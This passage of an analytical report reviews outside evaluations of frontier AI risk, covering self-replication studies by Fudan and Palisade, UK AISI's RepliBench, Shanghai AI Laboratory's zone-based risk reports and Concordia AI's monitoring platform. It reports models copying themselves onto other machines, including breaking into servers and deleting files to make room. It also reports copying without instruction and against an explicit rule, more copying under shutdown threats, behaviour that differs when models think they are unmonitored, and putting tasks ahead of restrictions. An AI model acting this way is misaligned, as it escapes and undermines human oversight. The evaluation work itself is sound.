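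A partial way around the problem was to give a closed model someone else's open weights to copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) did this at Palisade Research in the United States, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their task was harder than Fudan's because the model first had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 installed a working copy of a Qwen model in 2 of 36 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none of 47, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 36. All the models were good at breaking in, so the older ones mostly failed at copying and starting the weights. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are far stronger than anything Fudan tested. Their failures make it more likely that the developers' low scores in 2024 came partly from harder tasks, though better elicitation might still have raised those scores.

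Air and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, a problem Fudan had not run into and one that an outsider using the public API can do little about.

In a later study, the Fudan group worked with researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI to test whether AI systems could break into servers without human help (Luo, Dai et al., 2026). This test doesn't require copying weights, so the study could include closed models.

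### How realistic was the test?

The most serious objection to the Fudan studies is that the setup made replication much easier than it would be outside the laboratory. In the larger study, the instruction contained the login details for the simulated cloud service. A second environment with a suitable GPU was ready, the launch scripts were available, and nobody was trying to stop the system. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves under harder conditions for decades. The threat that METR described in 2023 also included earning money, buying computing power with it and adapting when a strategy failed.

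Pan and colleagues replied that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities, and that they were testing replication. They pointed out that users already give agents access to other machines, for example to help manage servers, and that an agent might come across login details in a file. A malicious user could also tell a system to replicate. They had also tried harsher conditions, in which the target machine lacked essential software, had occupied network ports or was short of disk space. Qwen2.5 72B still found ways around these obstacles, including deleting files on the target to make room.

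The reply is fairly convincing about access, since people do give agents login details, but weaker about hardware. The target environment had an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU, and few machines an agent might come across have anything like it. Smaller models avoid this problem, but they succeeded less often. The experiments support the claim that a model can install and start a copy of itself on a machine prepared for the purpose. The "red line" in the first paper's title suggests something closer to escape, but the group left the more demanding scenarios, in which a system first acquires its own resources, to future work.

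The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, is a broader test of the same risk. The institute divided self-replication into four abilities and wrote 20 families of tasks to measure them separately: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running while evading human control. A model that lacks any of these abilities probably can't replicate, but a model that has all of them might still fail to combine them. The institute has said that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

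The best model in the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on a generous measure called pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model reaches 50% on it with a success rate of only about 7% per attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

Fudan counted 11 models as successful, using a standard of one success in ten trials. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on the hardest variants in 9 of the 20 task families. The models failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

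Scores have since risen quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models passed 60% by summer 2025. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

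Fudan's much weaker models often managed to install a copy, probably because the setups differed. *RepliBench* includes building a lasting deployment from scratch, while Fudan's models had launch scripts and only had to produce a copy that answered a greeting. If so, both sets of results can be right, and Fudan's provide little evidence about the stages that the UK institute found hardest.

### Who could still act

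The Fudan group posted *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* on 9 December 2024. The larger study followed in March 2025, so its publication lags are given as ranges that cover the whole month.

| Model | Release | Successful trials | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 July 2024 | 5 of 10 | 139 days |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19 September 2024 | 9 of 10 | 81 days |
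| Qwen2.5 32B | 19 September 2024 | 7 of 10 | 163 to 193 days |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 18 November 2024 | 7 of 10 | 103 to 133 days |

Even the shortest of these lags is more than three times UK AISI's 25 days for GPT-6 Astra. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, three days before the first Fudan paper appeared, so one of the paper's two models already had a successor. In the larger study, Llama 3.3 70B got further through the task on average than the model it succeeded.

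A shorter lag would have made the warning more useful, but it wouldn't have allowed a recall. Even if Meta and Alibaba had removed the download pages, existing copies would have kept working. Only a test before the weights were published could have led a developer to withhold them, and an outside group that relies on downloads can't run one.

Publishing a model's weights also changes the risk from self-replication. If a closed model copied its weights to an outside server, its developer would lose control of them, but with advance warning could improve security first. The weights of Llama 3.1 were already on machines around the world, so the new danger was that copies would run unsupervised.

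Most of the remedies Pan and colleagues proposed were for future models. Developers could remove material about AI agents from the training data, though the group conceded that this would hurt coding ability. They could also edit a model's behaviour to suppress replication, or train the next generation to refuse, but anyone who downloads an open model can undo that refusal training quickly and cheaply. People who run agents could act on the findings immediately by limiting which machines and login details an agent can reach.

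Neither Meta nor Alibaba, which developed the models, appears to have responded publicly. The Fudan team's web page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, says that the UK Prime Minister's AI adviser expressed concern and that the team worked with Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the AI summit in France to build consensus on the risk. It doesn't name any measure that a government or company took as a result. The press paid more attention, and AIwire was still covering the first paper seven weeks after it appeared, in *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025).

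UK AISI's findings have an audience in government. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the institute, and the government funds research on loss of control. Fudan's papers had no comparable route to the American companies whose assessments they disputed. OpenAI has since moved self-replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release, and Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, as Air and colleagues point out.

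Seventeen months after the first Fudan paper, Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described the Palisade study as reportedly "the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication". Air and colleagues had claimed only to be the first to show a model breaking into a machine and then copying itself there, and they credited Fudan with demonstrating the copying.

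## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports on released models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tried to cover severe AI risks as a whole, whereas Fudan's studies covered one ability. Like Fudan, it tested models that anyone could already download or pay to use. Its July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, has results on seven risks: cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. Version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, updates five of these but has no new tests of biological and chemical weapons or of collusion.

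### Green, yellow and red zones

The laboratory judges models by a scheme from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI. For each risk, evaluators ask where someone would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities the harm requires. They then set a red line at an outcome that nobody should accept and a yellow line as an early warning. Developers can release a model in the green zone routinely, as long as they keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone they should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both.

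The laboratory's main conclusion in July 2025 was that no model had crossed a red line. But it acknowledged that its tests couldn't assess the red line in four of the seven areas, so for those areas the conclusion means only that nobody had measured a crossing. For cyber offence, it wrote that existing benchmarks were not comprehensive or realistic enough, and it gave similar explanations for persuasion, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

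The yellow lines are numbers, so readers can check them. The laboratory expresses them as "safety scores", where higher is safer. Restated as success rates, four of them look like this:

| Test | Yellow line | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking puzzles | 40% | 25% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| PACEbench simulated attacks | 50% | 41.7% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Troubleshooting biology protocols | 58.7% | 55% | o4-mini |
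| Changing people's opinions | 60% | 63.1% | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The biology line is the average score of human experts. The laboratory proposed the two cyber lines after seeing the results and didn't explain why it chose 40% and 50%.

The laboratory also reported that no model had crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, although DeepSeek-R1-0528 did cross it in one of two experiments. Both experiments compared how models behaved when told they were being monitored and when told they were not. The laboratory gave more weight to the experiment in which the model did not cross the line, which it thought was closer to real AI development.

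### Which models, and how the laboratory reached them

| | July 2025 report | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B), Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B), QwQ-32B, Qwen3 (8B, 32B), DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2, Seed-OSS-36B, MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7, Hunyuan-A13B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
| Closed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, o4-mini | Qwen3-Max, Doubao Seed 1.8, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |

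For the July report, the laboratory reached all five closed models through their vendors' APIs, which American companies restrict for users in China. It ran ten of the thirteen open models on its own machines. It used vendors' APIs for the other three, Llama 3.1 405B and two DeepSeek models, in DeepSeek's case because it lacked the computing power to run them. One of the two, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was the strongest open model in the cyber tests.

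All the models on the two lists were already public, so the laboratory didn't need early access from any developer. Neither list includes any of the models the laboratory trains itself.

Chinese developers made eight of the eighteen models in the July report and eight of the thirteen in version 1.5. The American models were often not their developers' strongest. OpenAI's o4-mini was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the faster, cheaper version, and the laboratory tested Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models in both reports. Cost probably explains some of these choices, but testing mid-range models makes a reassuring verdict more likely.

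### Cyber offence

The laboratory ran two cyber tests in July 2025. One was Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. Each model had a Linux machine with hacking tools and internet access, and a prompt that gave only the essential facts. It got one run per puzzle, with three chances to submit an answer and a limit of 30 messages, or about 15 rounds of giving a command and reading the result.

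DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved ten puzzles, and o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 solved nine each. Most of the solved puzzles were easy ones that the first human team had finished in under 11 minutes.

PACEbench, the laboratory's own benchmark, comes closer to a real attack. It had 15 scenarios: nine with a single known vulnerability, three with several machines, one chained attack across two networks, and two with a firewall. Models could use professional security tools. They had up to 150 steps and five attempts at each scenario, and needed to succeed only once. For the nine single-vulnerability scenarios, the laboratory tried both a short prompt and one that described the solution.

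Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7%, o4-mini scored 38.3%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best open model, scored 13.3%. No model finished the chained attack or got past the properly configured firewall.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 41.7% is closer to the yellow line at 50% than it looks. The nine single vulnerabilities make up 30% of the score. If they count equally, each is worth about 3.3 points, so three more would have taken the model to 51.7%. A model could therefore cross the line without completing a chained attack, which would make crossing it less alarming than the word "attack" suggests.

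Tight message limits may have lowered the scores. Thirty messages is very few compared with the 50 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI allows on its puzzles, and many of the Cybench failures occurred because models reached the limit. The laboratory noticed that 83 of the 90 successes came on the first submission and took this as a sign that models can't correct their mistakes. But 15 rounds give a model little time to find out what went wrong, so the limit could have produced the same pattern.

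The laboratory didn't vary the limits, but it ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's Cybench score from 5% to 17.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 0% to 5%. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested only without reasoning.

Another problem is that the laboratory had no separate category for refusals when it sorted Cybench failures. It used only two, reaching the message limit and using up the three submissions. Its prompts told the model that it was a security professional or a member of an authorised-sounding attack team, which probably made refusals less common. But models can still refuse this kind of task often, as GPT-5.4 did in the Palisade study.

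The laboratory did not use helpful-only models or fine-tuning in any of its July cyber or biology tests. It had no choice with closed models, which it could access only through the public API. But it could have trained the open models it ran on its own machines to stop refusing requests or to use the tools.

The laboratory did use training for other purposes in version 1.5. It found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. It also trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62%. So it evidently had the skills and hardware to fine-tune some models.

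Version 1.5 also added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, for a total of 32. It reports that models solved easy and medium hacking puzzles but consistently failed those that need long-term planning. That finding was out of date about two months later, when UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model.

### Biological weapons

The laboratory itself doubted the green rating for biology. It wrote that it had tested the models under "low-elicitation conditions" and that stronger elicitation might already push them over the yellow line. Its results make this quite plausible.

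The laboratory measured practical skill with two public tests. BioLP-Bench asks a model to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, and ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about fixing experiments. The experts scored 38.4% and 79.0%, so the line is their average:

(38.4 + 79.0) / 2 = 58.7

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and 64.8%, averaging about 55%. It beat the experts on BioLP-Bench, but its lower ProtocolQA score kept it below the line.

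Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 54.3% with reasoning turned off. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 45.5% with reasoning off and 51.8% with it on, a gain of 6.3 points. The same gain would have put Claude Sonnet 4 at about 60.5%, past the yellow line. One model's gain is a rough guide to another's, but turning on reasoning, which every paying user can do, could have changed whether the model crossed the line.

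Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, together with Sonnet 4 and placed Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because of its biological abilities. The laboratory cites those safeguards as a sign that risks were moving faster than evaluations, but it didn't include Opus 4 among the models it tested.

For hazardous knowledge, the laboratory used a different yellow line, based on a safety score. The score is the average of four rates: a model's error rates on WMDP and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful questions. Most models crossed the yellow line. All of them scored above the 60.5% that two human experts achieved on the biology part of WMDP, and o4-mini reached 87.7%. On one set of harmful questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% with reasoning on, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 refused 12.8%.

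Combining the two hides a serious problem with open models. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, scores about 64% for safety, well above the 55% line, mainly because it refused all the questions in one set and 74% in the other. If someone removed its refusals, its score would fall to about 20%. Since anyone who downloads the model can do this cheaply, refusal rates should count for little in judging open-weight models.

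High scores on these tests don't prove that a model would help someone build a weapon. The laboratory noted that earlier studies had found no significant advantage for people using such models over people with only the internet. It did not run such a study itself, and it lacked access to more hazardous private question sets. The absence of new biology tests from version 1.5 therefore matters more, because biology was the area of greatest doubt in the July report.

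### Persuasion and unprompted copying

The laboratory also tested how well models persuade people. Its 8,913 participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a model for more than five turns, and rated it again. The topics included nuclear energy and banning disposable plastic. The laboratory instructed the model to move each person towards the opposite view while posing as a helpful assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 63.1% of conversations and crossed the yellow line, while Qwen2.5 72B, the least persuasive model, succeeded in 41.1%.

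These figures probably overstate the models' influence. The laboratory describes no control group, and it counted any movement in the intended direction as a success. Someone who starts at 1 can only move up, so some of the shifts would have happened without a persuasive model. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same bias affects them all.

In its self-replication test, the laboratory checked whether agents copy themselves without being told to, a question the Fudan studies had left mostly open. Each model had to keep an online service running properly while heavy traffic slowed it down. The instructions didn't mention copying, but they pointed to a manual for Kubernetes, the software that ran the service and can start more copies of it. Adding copies is the normal response to heavy traffic, so it shows competence at least as much as a drive to spread. For closed models,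 which Fudan had left out, the copies contained only the program that called the vendor's API.

Many models copied themselves in all ten trials. The Claude models stopped at the number of copies they needed, while Qwen2.5 72B and QwQ-32B made too many every time. The laboratory then repeated the test with four models and added a rule against consuming any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, and Qwen3-32B in nine.

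The laboratory nevertheless described Claude Sonnet 4's risk as minimal, because it never made more copies than it needed. Its formula for the safety score has the same weakness:

safety = 1 − copying rate × (0.5 × rate of excess copying + 0.5 × number of copies, scaled to between 0 and 1)

If a model never makes excess copies, its score can't fall below 0.5, which is above the yellow line of 0.4. Such a model can therefore break an explicit rule in every trial and remain in the green zone.

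The laboratory also threatened to shut the agents down if they failed. With the threat, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials, up from two. The laboratory attributed the increase to survival pressure, but one extra trial is far too little evidence for that.

### What a verdict on a model "as sold" can support

If a closed model tested through its public API crosses no yellow line, an ordinary customer probably can't get the dangerous performance out of it with modest effort. This result doesn't cover a customer who bypasses the safeguards or spends much more, or someone who steals the weights.

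The lack of a control group weakens the yellow verdict on Claude Sonnet 4's persuasion. In general, though, the laboratory's yellow verdicts deserve more trust than its green ones, because a model may be more capable than its test scores show.

For cyber offence, the laboratory placed every model on the safe side of the yellow line, but a few sentences later wrote that it couldn't rule out that frontier models had crossed it. For persuasion, it warned that vendors' hidden safety layers might have affected the closed models. The same warning applies to the cyber tests, where a filter would have lowered the scores without anyone noticing.

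### How old the results were

The laboratory finished testing for its first report on 10 July 2025 and published it the same month. It finished testing for version 1.5 on 31 January 2026 and published it 15 days later. Most of the lag between the models' release and the reports came from testing models that were already months old. The dates below are the release date for Llama and, for the other models, the dates in their version names, which are close to their release dates. Lags for the July report are ranges that assume publication between 10 and 31 July.

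| Model | Version or release date | Report | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | July 2025 | 352 to 373 days |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | July 2025 | 232 to 253 days |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | July 2025 | 85 to 106 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | July 2025 | 57 to 78 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | July 2025 | 43 to 64 days |
| Kimi K2 | 5 September 2025 | Version 1.5 | 163 days |
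| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Version 1.5 | 66 days |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 28 December 2025 | Version 1.5 | 49 days |

At least six of the eighteen models in the July report already had a newer replacement on the same list: Llama 3.1 70B, the three Qwen2.5 models, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The laboratory included older versions to see how risk changes between generations. Of the models in version 1.5, at least Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had newer versions by November 2025, more than two months before testing closed.

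The laboratory justified its update with METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would have doubled about once between the end of testing for the July report and the end of testing for version 1.5.

### Who could act on the results

The yellow zone calls for controlled deployment, which only a developer can provide. Anthropic or OpenAI could have tightened the filters on an API, but Alibaba couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the worst performers in the self-replication test. The laboratory addressed its recommendations to "frontier model providers" in general and had no agreement obliging any of them to respond.

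In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe the laboratory's July report as one of several rigorous recent assessments, along with the Future of Life Institute's index. They also criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on known hazards and relying too much on recycled datasets, and the second criticism fits the laboratory's biology tests. Their own benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech to loss of control, and they ran it on 22 released models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. They also applied five jailbreaks, which are methods of tricking a model into dropping its safeguards. The Llama models had looked robust to direct requests, but jailbreaks raised the success rate of attacks on them several-fold or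 more. The Claude models held up well, and in some cases jailbreaks succeeded less often than direct requests. These tests show how easily safeguards fail, which the laboratory's refusal rates for biology can't. They are less informative about what a model could do for an attacker once the safeguards are gone, because Tong and colleagues mostly measured whether models behave safely.

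## Concordia AI's quarterly monitoring through public APIs

Shanghai AI Laboratory changed most of its models and several of its tests between its two reports, making it hard to track any one developer across them. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the laboratory's risk framework, built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to make such tracking possible. The platform runs the same set of benchmarks on every model and runs them again in later editions.

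Concordia launched the platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The report covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It looked at four areas of risk: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer reliably direct or stop. Concordia argued that developers' own assessments lack a common standard and independent checks, and that one-off tests by outsiders don't track change over time.

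*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia wrote with the developer Z.ai, calls Concordia an "independent social enterprise". Concordia is not a university group or a government body. It also offers consulting, so it may end up rating companies it works with. The benchmarks named in its first report are public, though, so anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test.

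### From test scores to a risk index

Concordia uses capability and safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks measure what a model knows or can do, such as solving a hacking puzzle or finding the error in a biology protocol. Safety benchmarks measure whether the model refuses harmful questions, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. Concordia derives a Capability Score and a Safety Score from the results and combines them in a Risk Index. A model that is more capable and less safe gets a higher index.

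The simplest formula with that property multiplies capability by the missing share of safety. It is an illustration and not Concordia's own formula, and the four models below are invented:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 6 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 28 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 85 | 70 | 25.5 |

Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. In the table, C and D are on the frontier. B is not, because C is both more capable and less safe, even though B's index is higher than D's. The frontier depends only on how the models rank on the two scores, while the index also depends on how the formula weights them, so someone who distrusts the formula can still use the frontier.

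Refusals can distort an index of this kind in two ways, by lowering measured capability and by raising measured safety. If model C refuses a random half of the hacking tasks in its capability test, its measured capability falls from 80 to 40 and its risk from 40 to 20. If an attacker removes the safeguards, the model has a capability of 80 and a safety of zero, so its risk is 80, four times the measured figure.

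### What the first report found

The highest Risk Index any model had reached rose in all four areas over the year before the report, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. But a running maximum can't fall, and each additional model is another chance to raise it, so it would tend to rise even if the typical model stayed the same. It is a reasonable measure if one badly protected model is enough to cause harm, since an attacker will pick the least protected one.

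OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. In cyber offence, biology and chemistry, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan.

The best scores on three cyber benchmarks rose quickly within a year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score a year earlier | Best score |
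|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for attacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting vulnerabilities | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag puzzles | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Concordia's best Cybench score, 40%, equals the yellow line that Shanghai AI Laboratory set in July 2025, which casts doubt on the laboratory's green rating. The two groups may have used different message limits or prompts, but that only strengthens the doubt, because a change of set-up or a few months of progress was apparently enough to bring a score up to the line.

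In biology, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at troubleshooting protocols. Two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, beat the experts on DNA cloning scenarios. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5 against the experts' 79. The best scores for chemistry knowledge rose only slightly, with little difference between models.

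Concordia thought most models had inadequate safeguards in biology, but its two sets of harmful questions gave quite different results. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% did, and about a third refused fewer than 20%. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the question set, and a developer could look responsible on one set and careless on the other.

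Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, and they made up most of the frontier. The first report also found that open-weight and closed models had broadly similar scores on both, although the very strongest models were mostly closed and open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. An open-weight model can still pose more risk than a closed model with similar scores, because refusals are a much weaker safeguard for open models.

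An ordinary API works well for testing jailbreaks because real attackers use the same interface. Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods. On a scale where higher means better protected, 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. Tong and colleagues, using five methods and a different list of models, also found that Claude held up well, so its result is unlikely to be due to Concordia's choice of methods.

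The evidence on loss of control is thinner. Concordia used MASK, a test of whether models answer honestly, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Four models scored above 80, and 30% of those tested scored below 50. Low honesty is a sensible early warning, but operators could still lose control of an honest model, and a dishonest one may lack the skills to do much harm. The UK institute's *RepliBench* is a closer test of the danger because it measures those skills directly.

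### The later editions

Concordia AI published its report on the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. The main result, which it announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. That fits the first report, in which loss of control had the largest rise in risk. A likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and customers and regulators ask them to do so. Training a model to be honest about itself is harder, and few customers would notice the difference.

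Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found a similar split when it tested DeepSeek's version 4.1. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the model was substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and came close to leading closed models in several areas. But in some cases it put finishing its task ahead of its operating restrictions. One model from one developer can't confirm an industry trend, and the Chinese state-owned newspaper relied on the company's account of its own work.

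On 19 July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, a far bigger change than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An edition seven weeks earlier had found that safeguards against misuse were improving.

Part of the rise is probably real, since cyber abilities in particular grew very fast in the first half of 2026, but the change of version may also have affected the numbers. Under the illustrative formula, doubling a model's capability while its safety stays the same only doubles its index. A severalfold rise requires a larger jump in capability, a fall in safety, or a change in how the index is measured.

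The best model scored 91.7 on CyberSecEval 2, which left little room for improvement, so the benchmark would soon have stopped showing progress. Any long-running monitor will face this problem. Concordia could keep such tests even as scores level off, or replace them and lose the ability to compare results with earlier editions. The usual remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same models for one edition, so that readers can see how much of the change in scores comes from the tests.

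### What a common procedure gains and loses

Concordia doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model sold to the public. Elsewhere in China, developers have to volunteer. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invites companies to register their models, tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, but to stay off Concordia's platform it would have to stop selling its model or block Concordia's account.

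Using the same tests on every model also makes Concordia's comparisons more useful than its absolute figures. If the prompts are too simple or the budgets too small, all the models score lower, but their ranking may stay the same. These limits may not lower every score equally, though. If newer models gain most from large budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues found, a fixed modest budget would make progress look slower than it is.

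Because Concordia covers 15 developers, nobody there works on one model for weeks. It runs a dozen or so benchmarks on every new model, so it can't give each one the budgets and simulated networks that UK AISI used for Mythos Preview, and it has no agent program tuned to each model. It also tests closed models with their filters on. Concordia could remove refusals from open-weight models or fine-tune them, but it would then no longer test open and closed models by the same procedure, which is the platform's main strength.

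Some models never reach a public API. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (when employees use a model for practical work) and external deployment. A monitor like Concordia's starts at the third stage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were at the first, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If developers' judgement is good, the models they release are the safer ones, so the platform's highest index may be well below that of the riskiest model in use inside a company.

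### Testing American models from China

Even at the third stage, Chinese evaluators have only partial access. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block API traffic from unsupported countries, including China. Anthropic already barred customers based in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies based in China. Neither rule specifically exempts safety testing by Chinese groups.

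The rules have not completely blocked Concordia's access. Its first report includes a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, more than three weeks after it announced the ownership rule. Concordia could get access through a cloud platform that resells the models or through a partner abroad, but the vendor or the reseller can cut off either route at any time. A reseller may also add its own filters or serve a different version of the model, which the evaluator would have trouble detecting.

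Anthropic has also started looking for misuse of its products from China. In July 2026 it acknowledged putting tracking code into Claude Code, its programming tool, to stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "backdoor", according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*, in which an unnamed Chinese security expert called the matter a case of double standards. Distillation is a real problem for Anthropic because it lets competitors copy abilities that cost a great deal to develop. But a benchmark run can look similar to the vendor, because one account sends thousands of systematic questions and stores every answer. Stricter detection may therefore also catch evaluators.

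The strongest cyber models are harder to access. In April 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely for defensive work. According to an opinion column in Business Standard, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access to both models. Less than two weeks later, it restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, after strengthening its safeguards and monitoring and agreeing to work more closely with the authorities.

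Programmes of this kind select customers who will use the model to defend their systems. Testing the model for the public's benefit isn't a reason for admission, and an evaluator from a rival country would be among the last to get in. An American university without an agreement may be shut out too. A limit on foreign nationals, taken literally, would also apply to British evaluators unless the government made an exception. As vetted access spreads, outside evaluators will increasingly need negotiated agreements like those of CAISI and UK AISI to test the most dangerous models.

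The restriction is reasonable, because a model that can take over a corporate network shouldn't be on sale to everyone, and attackers could use any public API that evaluators use. But it means the remaining testers all depend on the developer's goodwill. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that closed systems limit what independent researchers can examine and that open weights give them more opportunities. Open weights do allow deeper access, but they also give everyone else the same access.

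### How soon a model appears

A quarterly report has a built-in delay. The edition for the first quarter of 2026 came out 59 days after the quarter ended. If it covered models released from 1 January through 31 March, it appeared between 59 and 148 days after their release, with an average of about 104 days if releases were spread evenly over the quarter. With the same even spread, a report published on the last day of the quarter would still appear an average of about 45 days after release.

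Concordia's three-month lag is much longer than UK AISI's 25 days for GPT-6 Astra. It is similar to the lags of Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, although Concordia's standard procedure should be quicker to run than their custom experiments. Three months is acceptable for following trends, since a late final point doesn't change a year-long trend much, but it is too long for a warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week after the quarter closed, and UK AISI had published results on two checkpoints before Concordia's edition appeared on 29 May.

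### Who has used the findings

Concordia has found audiences for the platform. SGInnovate, a technology investor owned by the Singapore government, listed a presentation of it at an event during Singapore AI Research Week 2026, alongside one on the Shanghai laboratory's framework. Version 2.0 launched at the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference that President Xi Jinping attended. Neither event shows that a regulator has used the platform's scores, and no government is publicly known to have based a decision on them.

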